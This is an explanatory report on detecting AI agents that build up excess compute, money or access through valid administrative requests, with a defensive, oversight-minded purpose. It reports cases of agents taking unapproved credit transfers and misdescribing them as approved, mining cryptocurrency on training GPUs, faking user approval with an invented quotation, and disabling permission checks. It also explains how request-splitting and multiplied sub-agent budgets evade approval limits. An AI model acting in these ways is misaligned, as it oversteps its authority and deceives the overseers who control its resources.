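# Detecting AI resource acquisition through legitimate administrative channels

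## How organizations grant compute, money and access

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that makes decisions and acts on them with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses roughly this definition. It considers workplace uses ranging from managing calendars to analyzing security data and deploying software. For any of these, an agent needs resources such as computer time, money to buy services, and permission to read files or change systems. It can often get more of them by filing a request, as an employee would.

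Security teams may miss an AI agent that acquires resources through legitimate administrative channels, because they mostly look for broken rules, such as a stolen password or an unapproved payment. An agent that fills in the right form and gets a manager's approval breaks no rule, but it may still end up with far more compute, money or access than its work requires. Detecting this build-up requires looking for signs other than rule violations.

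A formally valid request meets every written rule, including those on which form to use, who can make the request, who must approve it, and how much it can ask for. Excess acquisition means holding more compute, money or access than the assigned task needs, whatever the reason. A formally valid request can still add to excess acquisition, and a request with a missing signature may be for something the task badly needs.

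Most requests go through the same stages. Someone describes a need on a form, and one or more people approve or refuse the request. If they approve it, the organization grants the resource. The requester uses it and later either returns what is left or applies to renew. Checks can happen at any stage. A preventive control can stop a request before anyone grants it, while a detective control finds a problem after the grant. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a manual for US agencies that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) revised in 2025, tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient. According to GAO, how well a detective control works depends on how soon someone acts on what it finds. Delay is a serious problem for compute because nobody can recover processing time that an agent has already used.

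### A compute allocation

NERSC, the US Department of Energy's supercomputing center in Berkeley, California, allocates computer time through a web form. Each project has a principal investigator, who is responsible for the work and the resources it receives. The applicant requests an amount in node-hours (one node-hour is an hour on one of the computers that make up the machine) and explains how they calculated it, so that reviewers can judge whether it is appropriate. They also forecast what share of the award the project will use each quarter. A program manager at the department then evaluates the request. Awards must be renewed every year. To renew, the investigator lists what the project achieved and initials a statement that they have audited its usage "to the best of my ability".

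Before the year ends, NERSC takes some unused hours from projects that lag behind their own quarterly forecasts and returns them to a reserve from which program managers can supply other projects. The figures in NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* show why this is useful. On October 1, 2024, 39.7% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial award of time on graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI work), and another 23.9% had already used that much. The remaining 36% or so were on pace to use less than 90%. Some of them had probably just started late, so this isn't a clean measure of how many projects asked for too much, but it does show that scientists' forecasts can differ considerably from their actual use.

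The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets a simpler rule for a different set of projects. A project that has used less than 25% of its hours by March 1, 2027 will lose half of its unused balance. For example, a project that has used 2,000 of its 10,000 hours will lose 4,000. Project leads can request an exemption in writing. Under both schemes, managers take back hours that a project hasn't used, but not hours that it used unnecessarily.

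A project that runs short of computing hours can ask for more. NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, describes its procedure in *Requesting a Resource Allocation Increase or Adjustment*. The project's lead sends an email stating the additional hours requested, the justification and the impact of a refusal. A reviewer asks for any clarification needed, then forwards the request for a decision, along with the balance left in the relevant reserve.

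AI companies have worked in a similar way. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that researchers could request "flex" compute between those meetings. According to Kahn's unnamed sources, executives routinely turned down flex requests from Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling future AI systems. A request can therefore follow the correct procedure and still be refused. When compute is scarce, approvers have to choose among claimants, which gives them a reason to ask questions that a manager with plenty to spare may never ask.

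### A purchase order

Spending usually involves more paperwork. Montclair State University's *Requisitions & Purchase Orders* describes a typical process. A department gathers quotes, confirms that its budget can cover the cost and submits a requisition, the formal request to buy. Budget managers, purchasing staff and sometimes specialists review the request, and the university expects them to check that it is complete, supported by the documents, compliant with policy and appropriate. Once they approve it, the requisition becomes a purchase order, which authorizes the supplier to deliver. The department records what arrives, and payment requires a three-way match between the order, the record of receipt and the supplier's invoice. Staff close the order after any returns.

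The match is a good defense against paying for goods that never came, but it doesn't check whether anyone needed them. An unnecessary order that arrives in full with a correct bill matches perfectly. Approvers judge need when they decide whether an order is "appropriate", and most of the evidence they have is the requester's own account.

More people tend to review larger purchases. An approval limit is the amount above which a request needs an additional or more senior approver. In the University of South Carolina's *Procure-to-Pay Business Cycle (Purchases Requiring a PO)*, a $10,000 threshold determines whether a second approver reviews the order. At SPU, another university, *Purchasing Authority Thresholds* lets the most junior roles with purchasing authority approve up to $2,000. The limits rise in steps to $75,000 for most vice presidents and are higher for more senior roles. Organizations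 also commonly use separation of duties, which divides a task so that no single party can complete it alone.

Approval limits spare senior staff from reviewing every small order. They also mean that the size of each order, rather than the buyer's running total, determines who reviews it.

### An access right

An access right is permission to log in to a system, read a set of files or run a command. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of safeguards that US federal agencies follow, covers access rights from request to removal. Under its account-management control, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, an organization specifies what each account may do, requires approval for new accounts, monitors account use and notifies the people in charge when an account is no longer needed. Each organization decides who fills these roles.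 In Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2 Account Management*, for instance, the approver is an official called the primary custodian.

NIST uses the principle of least privilege to define how much access is enough. As worded in STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, the principle is that organizations should allow users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access necessary for their assigned tasks. An AI agent working for an employee is such a process, so the principle already applies to it. The definition of excess acquisition above applies the same standard to compute and money.

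Unlike a budget, an access right does not run out with use. An agent that needed a database for one afternoon in March can still open it in November unless someone has removed the permission, so organizations have to limit access through expiry dates and reviews. Under NLR's *Allocation and User Account Policies*, an account becomes inactive after 60 days without a login. It is retired when the user's agreement to the rules lapses, typically after a year, or when it has had no link to an active or expired project for three months. The 60-day rule assumes that users stop logging in to systems they no longer need. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but software that connects on a schedule may keep logging in. NIST therefore has a further control, described in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*, which requires someone to check periodically whether each privilege is still needed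 and to remove or reassign those that are not.

### Valid one at a time, excessive in total

In all three channels, most rules apply to individual requests. An approver can check the form for the requester's name, the amount, the account that will pay and the stated reason. GAO similarly describes valid transactions as those that actually occurred, relate to the organization and were handled by staff according to prescribed procedures, without requiring that they were needed.

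To tell whether an agent has acquired too much, someone has to know its cumulative holdings, which are everything the organization has granted it that it has not given back, including compute hours it has already spent. Request forms may not include this total, and it may not exist anywhere. Purchasing staff count dollars, the computing center counts hours, and the IT department keeps a list of permissions, with no common unit for adding them up.

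Budgets and quotas do add requests together. But a budget caps what a department may spend, and an agent can accumulate a large surplus inside a department that is well under its cap. GAO also wants managers to review whole activities, for example by comparing actual performance with plans, though it observes that a control is generally more precise when staff apply it at a more detailed level. That is surely right for catching a wrong payment, but examining each request more closely does not show how much an agent has acquired in total.

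The total is then compared with a need estimate, which is a figure for what the task requires, made by someone other than the requester. The justification on a NERSC form doesn't qualify because the applicant writes it, though a reviewer could use it as a starting point. For routine work, an experienced colleague can often estimate the need from past jobs. Estimating what an agent needs is harder. In 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. The need estimate for such an agent is really a range, so an overshoot of a few percent means very little.

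### An invented example

The following example is an invention, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent works on a data-cleaning project at a company. Over a 13-week quarter it files 30 requests for 900 GPU-hours each, a GPU-hour being one hour on one GPU. One manager approves requests under 1,000 GPU-hours, and larger ones need a second approver. Every form is correct. The manager approves all 30 and the agent gives nothing back, so its cumulative holdings at the end of the quarter are

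30 × 900 = 27,000 GPU-hours.

The project needs 12,000 GPU-hours, according to an independent estimate. The agent has received 27,000, which is 15,000 more than the estimate, or 2.25 times as much.

The manager sees very little of this. Each request is for 900 GPU-hours, a plausible 7.5% of the estimated need, and a new one arrives about every three days. The project can use all 11,700 GPU-hours from the first 13 requests. The 14th raises the total to 12,600, which exceeds the estimate, about six weeks into the quarter if the requests are evenly spaced. Its form could be identical to the 13th except for the date. A single request for 27,000 GPU-hours would have been 27 times the approval limit and would have gone to a second approver, but one manager approves the same total alone when it is split into small requests.

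All of this depends on the estimate of 12,000 GPU-hours. If the project really needed 18,000, the agent would still have 9,000 too many. The excess would disappear only if the true need were at least 2.25 times the estimate, which would be a large error, though perhaps not unheard of for a new kind of work.

### Three causes, one set of records

Nobody could tell from the 30 forms why the agent asked for so much. It may want the spare 15,000 GPU-hours for a purpose nobody assigned, which is the explanation that worries safety researchers. It may instead be padding its requests to make sure it can finish its task, which is sensible if running out of compute halfway through counts as failure and a surplus carries no penalty. Or a person may have asked for too much, for example if the project lead planned around last year's much larger dataset and told the agent to book 900 GPU-hours every three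 days.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a power-seeking agent, which escapes its original environment and acquires resources autonomously, from an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed and that optimizes beyond its intended parameters. It treats the institutional cases as the nearer-term priority for detection because they require only capabilities that already exist. This distinction does not match the causes above. An agent could pursue its own ends through ordinary request forms without escaping anything, and neither category covers a project lead who overestimated what the job needed.

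The right remedy for excess acquisition depends on its cause. An agent that over-provisions needs a tighter budget or better instructions. If the project lead is the cause, someone should talk to them. An agent pursuing its own goals should probably lose its access the same day. The organization can take back any remaining surplus before it knows the cause, which is why the definition of excess acquisition doesn't specify a reason. To find the cause, an investigator has to look beyond the request file to the agent's instructions and the logs of what it ran.

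## What AI agents have been seen to acquire beyond their tasks

Most of the direct evidence of AI agents acquiring more than their tasks require comes from sandboxes, which are isolated computer systems where researchers can record every command an agent runs. Accounts from real use are fewer and less complete. Hardly any of this work was designed to study request forms, so it provides only indirect evidence about formally valid requests.

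### Seven models in charge of a Linux machine

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven language models as administrators of a sandboxed Linux machine, working under the principle of least privilege. In one long conversation, each model went through ten tasks, such as setting up remote login or stopping a program that was hogging the processor. It had up to 25 turns per task, and on each turn it returned a command and a note of its reasoning. The study looked for power-seeking, defined as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task needs. The resource part of this definition is close to excess acquisition.

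A simple solution was enough for every task, but going further offered a possible advantage. For example, one task asked for a new account that would let an auditor read certain logs. If a model created the account and also gave itself passwordless administrator rights, Azarm and colleagues counted that as increased autonomy. Their other four categories are self-preservation, resource acquisition (such as hoarding or collecting unneeded data), environment modification and strategic concealment.

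Each model ran under four conditions: instructions with no added pressure, a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and both warnings together. With ten runs per condition, this came to 2,800 tasks.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the logs and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human annotators reviewed all 51 and confirmed 40, or 1.43% of the total. After correcting for the judge's errors, the rates by model ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other five models were all below 1.6%. The warnings had no clear effect. On average, the judge flagged 2.00% of tasks without them, 1.00% with the termination threat alone and 2.14% in the other two conditions.

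Resource acquisition averaged 0.87%, well below the 2.38% for environment modification. These figures are averages of scores between 0 and 1, not shares of tasks, and they fit poorly with the overall flags. For example, GPT-5-mini had by far the highest score for resource acquisition, 3.7%, but its corrected rate for power-seeking as a whole was only 0.28%. The 0.87% is best taken as a rough sign that the behavior was uncommon.

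Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, appearing in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a measure of difficulty, and the relationship held when they compared runs of the same task. Among individual models, however, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed a significant correlation. Power-seeking may also be partly the cause of the longer runs, because a model that finishes its task and then starts on something else uses extra turns.

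Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions listed the names of all ten tasks, and it treated the list as permission to continue past the one it was assigned. In one run it finished a log summary on its second turn, then began building a data pipeline that nobody had assigned and installed two software packages for it. The judge reasonably flagged this because the machine ended up with software the task didn't need. But the model seems to have misunderstood its assignment, and nothing in its notes suggests a plan to gain an advantage. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of the Gemini result to hallucination, meaning the model acted on information it had made up. Not showing the model the whole list might be enough to prevent this.

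Grok 4 Fast's clean record may be due as much to giving up early as to restraint. It tended to abandon hard tasks after four or five turns, and it completed at most 43% of tasks.

The human check was much less thorough for the tasks that the judge had passed. Annotators reviewed a random sample of 51, then some more, and agreed with the judge every time. The researchers then assumed that all 2,749 were benign. Finding no misses in 51 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of almost 6%, or about 160 missed tasks, which is four times as many as the annotators confirmed. The additional samples lower this limit, but Azarm and colleagues don't say how many there were. In a positive control, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to acquire more privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can recognize blatant cases, but not how well it recognizes mild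 ones.

The researchers tuned the judge to ignore unneeded privilege escalation where this was standard practice, such as running a command as administrator out of habit. That choice is sensible for a study of power-seeking, but it excludes some of the cases that matter most for excess acquisition. The models tested also predate the latest releases. They already controlled the machine and ran commands on it directly, so the results show what agents take for themselves but provide little evidence about what they ask for.

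### Asking first, then taking

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses tasks that look more like office work. In one, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can adjust the services and request a budget extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance approval that policy requires. In another, the agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline. It can use its own account and request priority, or use a higher-limit account that it wasn't assigned.

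Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%) across ten models, seven tasks and eight versions of each task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official route was open, agents completed the task through it in 95.7% of runs.

Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the baseline version, and in 37 when the official route was blocked, with the official tools present but unable to complete the task. In 83 of the 86 cases, the researchers found clear evidence in the logs that the agent took the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In one blocked run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, remarking that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

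The period just after a refused or stalled request therefore deserves some attention, and organizations can make it less risky. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving agents an approved way to report that they were stuck cut the shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

Some agents also misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorized transfer of credits a "finance-approved credit transfer". Anyone who relied on that summary would have thought the transfer was formally valid.

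Two versions of the tasks provide evidence about hoarding. Policy permitted the shortcut in both. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task, but almost never when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. Not every shortcut involved resources, but the pattern suggests that these agents took things because they seemed useful for the task, and rarely just because they had the opportunity.

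The study measured which route an agent chose but not how much it requested, so an agent that asked for an extension twice as large as it needed would presumably have counted as well behaved.

Agents' behavior also depends on how clearly the limits of a task are stated. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and recorded what else they did. When the prompt stated which actions the user had authorized, Claude Code never overstepped. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the matched scenarios. The surrounding software also made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across agent products, and the product that asks before continuing had the lowest rates. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on this work, reports overstepping in 19.51% of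 harmless tasks, using scenarios designed to bring it out. Much of the behavior in both studies is deletion or careless handling of passwords, so these percentages reflect agents misjudging their authority more than accumulating resources.

### Cases from training and real use

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The cases are scored for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), overreach includes acquiring or using resources the agent was not meant to have, escaping sandboxes, and getting around safeguards.

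The 44 cases were selected, so they can't be used to calculate how often such behavior occurs. METR took 18 from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Anthropic accounts for almost half the list largely because it publishes so much. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* still cited the 44 figure after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That intrusion was an outright break-in of the kind security teams already watch for.

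The list includes only actions that were clearly against the user's intention. An agent that asks for 900 GPU-hours when 400 would do, and gets a manager's approval, would probably not qualify, so the list is weak evidence on whether agents do this. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

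*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the best-known case of diverted compute, which occurred during the training of an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. ROME's developers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts continued, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection from a company server to an outside address. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the agent's tasks.

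The team had already provided those GPUs for training, and ROME did not request them, so a review of allocation records would have found every GPU properly assigned even though ROME was misusing them. The developers give no figure for the computing time lost.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has newer figures from the company's internal use. Monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, an experiment needed computing capacity that another job was using. Deleting that job required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check with a quotation the user had never written. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, it wrote scripts to launch further agents with their permission checks turned off.

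These percentages are much smaller than the 1.43% in SysAdmin, but they measure something different. A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can take dozens. Anthropic's monitoring also covers ordinary work, where many tasks give the model no reason to get around a restriction. In a test that did give its models a reason, Anthropic started computer tasks at a login screen without supplying a password, and every model tried to obtain or guess credentials in every run. Anthropic traced this behavior partly to training environments that had accidentally rewarded it, and has removed those environments from future training runs.

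OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also less prone to unauthorized transactions and excessive access in tests of office work. The drop in flags is an improvement, but its practical significance depends on how often Sol was flagged.

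The case closest to a formally valid request is also the least well documented. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never*, recounts that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for services from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that he hadn't asked for. The story deserves some caution because it is second-hand, gives no amounts and appears in an article about a Solo.io product for monitoring agents. If the agent used Posta's own account, the order would have looked ordinary to Amazon.

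| Case | What the agent obtained or sought | Route | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, in training | GPU time for mining | Misuse of GPUs already provided; no request | Firewall alerts |
| Fable 5.1, inside Anthropic | Compute tied up in another job | Approval check passed with an invented quotation | Monitoring of the model's output |
| Fable 5.1, inside Anthropic | Agents without permission checks | Bypass of permission settings | Monitoring of the model's output |
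| GLM-5.1, in a sandbox | 500 credits from another team | Transfer without finance approval, after trying the official route | Automatic scoring |
| Posta's agent | AWS services | Possibly an ordinary sign-up | The user |

Agents broke a rule in four of the five cases, and the fifth is uncertain. This could mean that agents seldom build up a surplus through valid requests, but it could equally reflect how the cases were found, because firewalls, monitors and scoring programs mostly detect violations.

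### Too rare to matter, or too slow to see

A manager could reasonably conclude from this evidence that the behavior is too rare to justify new controls. Annotators confirmed power-seeking of any kind in fewer than 2% of SysAdmin tasks, and some of those cases reflected confusion. Agents that had a working official route nearly always used it, and they almost never pursued resources that didn't help with the task. Every extra check also delays every legitimate request. When so few cases are truly bad, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

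The main reply is that none of these tests ran long enough. SysAdmin allowed at most 250 turns across ten tasks, and Azarm and colleagues themselves suggest tests that span days or weeks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their scenarios lack long-running memory and persistent institutions. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated behavioral audit covers very long tasks relatively thinly. In the invented data-cleaning example, the agent's surplus began only in about the sixth week, so a test that stopped after a month would have missed it.

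Both positions can be right about the same agent. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent picks up one unneeded access right in every 200 tasks. A ten-task test would catch this about 5% of the time. At 20 tasks each working day, the agent would complete 1,300 tasks in a 13-week quarter and collect six or seven surplus rights, which it would keep until someone revoked them. Compute doesn't necessarily build up this way, because an agent can use too much in one task and request too little in the next.

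A ten-task test would miss slow accumulation, but that isn't evidence that slow accumulation is happening, and the same argument could excuse any negative result. Slow accumulation is currently a plausible concern with very little data for or against it. Companies that have run agents for several months could supply some data without building a new benchmark, by comparing each agent's cumulative holdings with an estimate of what its tasks required. This would cost far less than adding an approval step and wouldn't delay any requests.

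## Knowing which requests come from the same agent

Comparing an agent's total holdings with its needs requires knowing which grants went to the same agent. In the invented data-cleaning project, one agent's 30 requests added up to 27,000 GPU-hours. If three copies of the agent had filed ten requests each, the records would show three requesters with 9,000 GPU-hours apiece, all below the estimated need of 12,000, though the project would still hold 27,000.

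Any control that relies on totals has this weakness, including quotas, spending caps and reviews of access rights. It matters less for employees, because a personnel office hires people one at a time and gives each a staff number, and inventing an extra employee takes forged paperwork. An agent, however, may start copies of itself as a normal part of its work.

### How records lose track of an agent

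When several agents share a service account, which is an account that belongs to software instead of a person, their requests are recorded under one identity. A reviewer who finds too much compute on the account can't tell which agent asked for it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026 that draws on public comments, describes a similar problem with the long-lived keys that developers give agents for outside services. Such a key doesn't establish who is using it, and anyone with a copy can make requests.

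Employees also give agents their passwords or run agents under their own accounts on work computers. According to NIST, sharing credentials with agents has quickly become common. An approver then sees a request under the name of, for example, a long-serving analyst, who may not know that the agent filed it. It is hard to work out later which requests came from the agent because the logs contain only the analyst's name.

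Other records make one requester look like several. An agent with a large job may create sub-agents to do parts of it, and one recent model, Kimi K2.5, can direct up to 100 of them. If the main agent and every sub-agent have their own accounts, the resources held for one job can be spread across as many as 101 records, some belonging to sub-agents that ran for a few minutes. Copies of an agent cause the same problem.

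When a company replaces an agent's model with a new version, it must decide whether to register the new version as a new agent. If it does, the count of requests restarts at zero, and the old agent's permissions may stay active. If it keeps the old entry, the count continues, but the new version inherits approvals that managers gave to a system that may have behaved differently.

### What counts as one agent

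Legal scholars face a similar question when they ask who is liable for harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and the group ends up using a defense contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the systems involved no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or 18.

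Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties every action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalize the right one. They argue that thin identity is insufficient because owners often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. A law that could punish only Walmart would do little to deter the employee, who knows the plan and could abandon it. Likewise, a penalty deters an AI system only if it falls on that system and affects its goals.

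Thin identity is more useful for handling excess acquisition than for assigning liability. A company can take back surplus GPU-hours without knowing whether three copies share a goal, as long as it knows that all three were working on the same project and who was responsible for them. Thick identity becomes useful when an investigator wants to know whether the surplus arose because the copies padded their requests independently or because they coordinated to build up a reserve.

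As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property in its own name, and every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate. Since AI systems need resources, above all compute, they expect those in charge of an A-corp to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Competition would gradually eliminate A-corps that chose badly. An agent would then be, roughly, the AI systems that share one set of assets.

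This would make counting easier, because an A-corp's holdings would appear in one set of accounts. But the sorting by goals is a prediction about the outcome of competition. An A-corp could also own far more than any task requires without doing anything wrong. The idea helps little inside an ordinary company, where the employer already owns all the compute and needs to know which agent is using it.

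A company can count requests in at least five ways. One is by sponsor, the named person responsible for an agent's access and spending.

| Count by | What goes into the total | What the total misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instance (one running copy) | Grants to that copy | Grants to other copies, sub-agents and restarted versions |
| Model | Grants to every agent that runs on the model | A surplus on one project, which is tiny beside the company-wide total; sub-agents on other models |
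| Task | Grants for one piece of work, whoever requested them | Small surpluses on many tasks; resources an agent keeps for a later task |
| Sponsor | Grants to all agents under one person | Grants to the same agent through other people |
| Budget | Spending from one account | Access rights, which usually have no price; grants from other budgets |

Counting by task is probably the best default, because a need estimate is also for a task. It would reveal all 27,000 GPU-hours in the three-copy example. It would do badly with an agent that requests 5% too much on each of 200 equal tasks. No single task would look unusual, but the surplus would be enough for ten more tasks, and a total by sponsor would have a better chance of revealing it. Counting by model is too coarse to find one agent's surplus, though it could show that a particular model habitually asks for too much. (Copies of a model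 also tend to make similar mistakes in judgment, which matters when one copy reviews another's request.)

A company can include a field for each of the five on its request form, so that a reviewer can add up the same grants in different ways. Booth and colleagues asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on its task. Having both a lasting identifier and a task label helps with counting.

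### An identity, a registry entry and a sponsor

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. In a simple version, the organization records the agent's identifier, sponsor, task and model in a registry before the agent starts work. It issues a credential for that identifier alone, and the request system rejects any form that arrives without one. Every grant goes on the agent's record. When the task ends, the sponsor closes the entry, cancels the credential and returns any resources that are left.

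Much of the technology for this already exists. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM, a standard that organizations could use to create, update and revoke agent identities across many systems. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that agents must never impersonate users and must act only when a user has delegated authority to them. A log would then show that an agent filed a request on the analyst's behalf, instead of showing only the analyst's name.

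A registry covers only the agents entered in it. An agent that an employee starts on a laptop under the employee's own account has no entry, and NIST acknowledges that such local use makes a central registry hard to maintain. Comparing the registry with the list of accounts that file requests would reveal an unregistered service account, but not an agent using an employee's login, because that account belongs to a real person entitled to use it.

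A sponsor remains responsible for an agent even after the agent's permission lapses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. How well sponsorship works depends on how many agents each person sponsors. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) relate this to "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They say it is crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. A sponsor with three agents might well notice that one of them requests 900 GPU-hours every three days, but a sponsor with 300 probably wouldn't, even if the registry were just as complete.

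Sponsors also have mixed incentives. Arbel and colleagues point out that people who risk liability for an AI system would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Similarly, a sponsor inside a company who expects blame for every surplus could have little reason to look for one. Companies may be wise to let sponsors return excess resources without penalty.

### Passing authority down a chain

Once agents create other agents, an identifier for each one is no longer enough. The organization also needs the delegation chain, which is the sequence of people and agents through which authority reached the one that acts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a chain that runs from a user to a coordinating agent, then to a sub-agent, then to a tool. Each new agent receives only the overlap between its predecessor's permissions and those its own role allows:

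new agent's permissions = predecessor's permissions ∩ role's permissions.

Suppose a coordinating agent can read sales and payroll files, and its sub-agent's role covers sales files and web searches. The sub-agent can then only read sales files. The surrounding software calculates the overlap between their permissions, so neither agent can enlarge it. The software also tracks six limits, including those on compute cost and the number of delegation steps, and these limits can only go down as one agent delegates to the next.

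Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions limits access better than it limits compute, because compute allowances add up. Four sub-agents that can read the same folder have no more access together than one has alone, but four that can each use 1,000 GPU-hours can use 4,000 in total.

Take a parent agent with a budget of 5,000 GPU-hours that creates four sub-agents. If it keeps 1,000 for itself and gives each sub-agent a 1,000-hour share of its own budget, the most they can spend together is

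1,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 5,000 GPU-hours.

If the system instead gives each sub-agent a fresh limit equal to the parent's, the total becomes

5,000 + 4 × 5,000 = 25,000 GPU-hours.

Suppose an agent approved for 5,000 GPU-hours creates four sub-agents, each with its own 5,000-hour limit. Together they have 25,000 GPU-hours, five times what anyone approved, though no agent has exceeded its limit or asked for an increase. If each sub-agent then created four more on the same terms, there would be 21 agents with 105,000 GPU-hours. If sub-agents instead received shares of the original agent's limit, the total would still be 5,000.

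Lowering the limit at each step doesn't solve this. With fresh limits of 4,000, every sub-agent has less than its parent, yet the five agents can spend 21,000 GPU-hours. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, identify this gap in *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents. Its dollar ceiling falls along the chain but applies separately to each token, the digital pass that carries an agent's authority, so other software has to keep track of total spending. They contrast it with an earlier system, Agent Contracts, in which the sub-agents' allocations R₁, R₂ and so on must satisfy

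R₁ + R₂ + … ≤ R(parent).

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, enforces a similar rule by reserving each sub-agent's spending limit from the parent's remaining budget and also charging the parent for everything the sub-agent spends. A human must sign for each new sub-agent, and a parent can't approve its sub-agent's requests. Signing seems manageable for four sub-agents, but 100 would require 100 signatures, and NIST warns that people who face too many prompts start approving them by reflex.

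Fixed shares can also leave one sub-agent short of hours while another has hours it will never use, and moving hours between them takes time. A parent agent that expects this has a reason to request a larger budget at the start.

Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when a message goes missing. Zhu and Wang give the example of a budget for two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the confirmation never arrives, so the controlling software treats A as having failed and returns its share to the budget. B spends that share, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments when they were authorized to make two, though neither tried to overspend. The fix is to keep A's share reserved until there is proof of whether its payment went through, or to write the share off permanently.

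Their proof that this keeps spending within the budget assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that agents can't bypass. They tested the method with simulated crashes, not in a working business. They also cite *Token Budgets*, which documents 63 budget overruns in production systems. This shows that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many systems ran normally.

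Keeping a chain within 5,000 GPU-hours doesn't show that it needed that many, and a second budget would start a second chain. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking employees and agents against the same organizational record. Before issuing a single-use credential, the system reserves the requested amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit. If the data-cleaning project had a total limit of 12,000 GPU-hours, this check would stop the 14th request regardless of which copy filed it. This prevents cumulative holdings from exceeding the total limit, as long as every copy's requests count toward that same limit.

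### Permissions that expire or need renewal

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a human issues the agent a digital credential that names the agent, the permission and a start and end time. The human can revoke the permission before the end time if the agent misbehaves. Ibrahim and Li also allow other conditions. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network.

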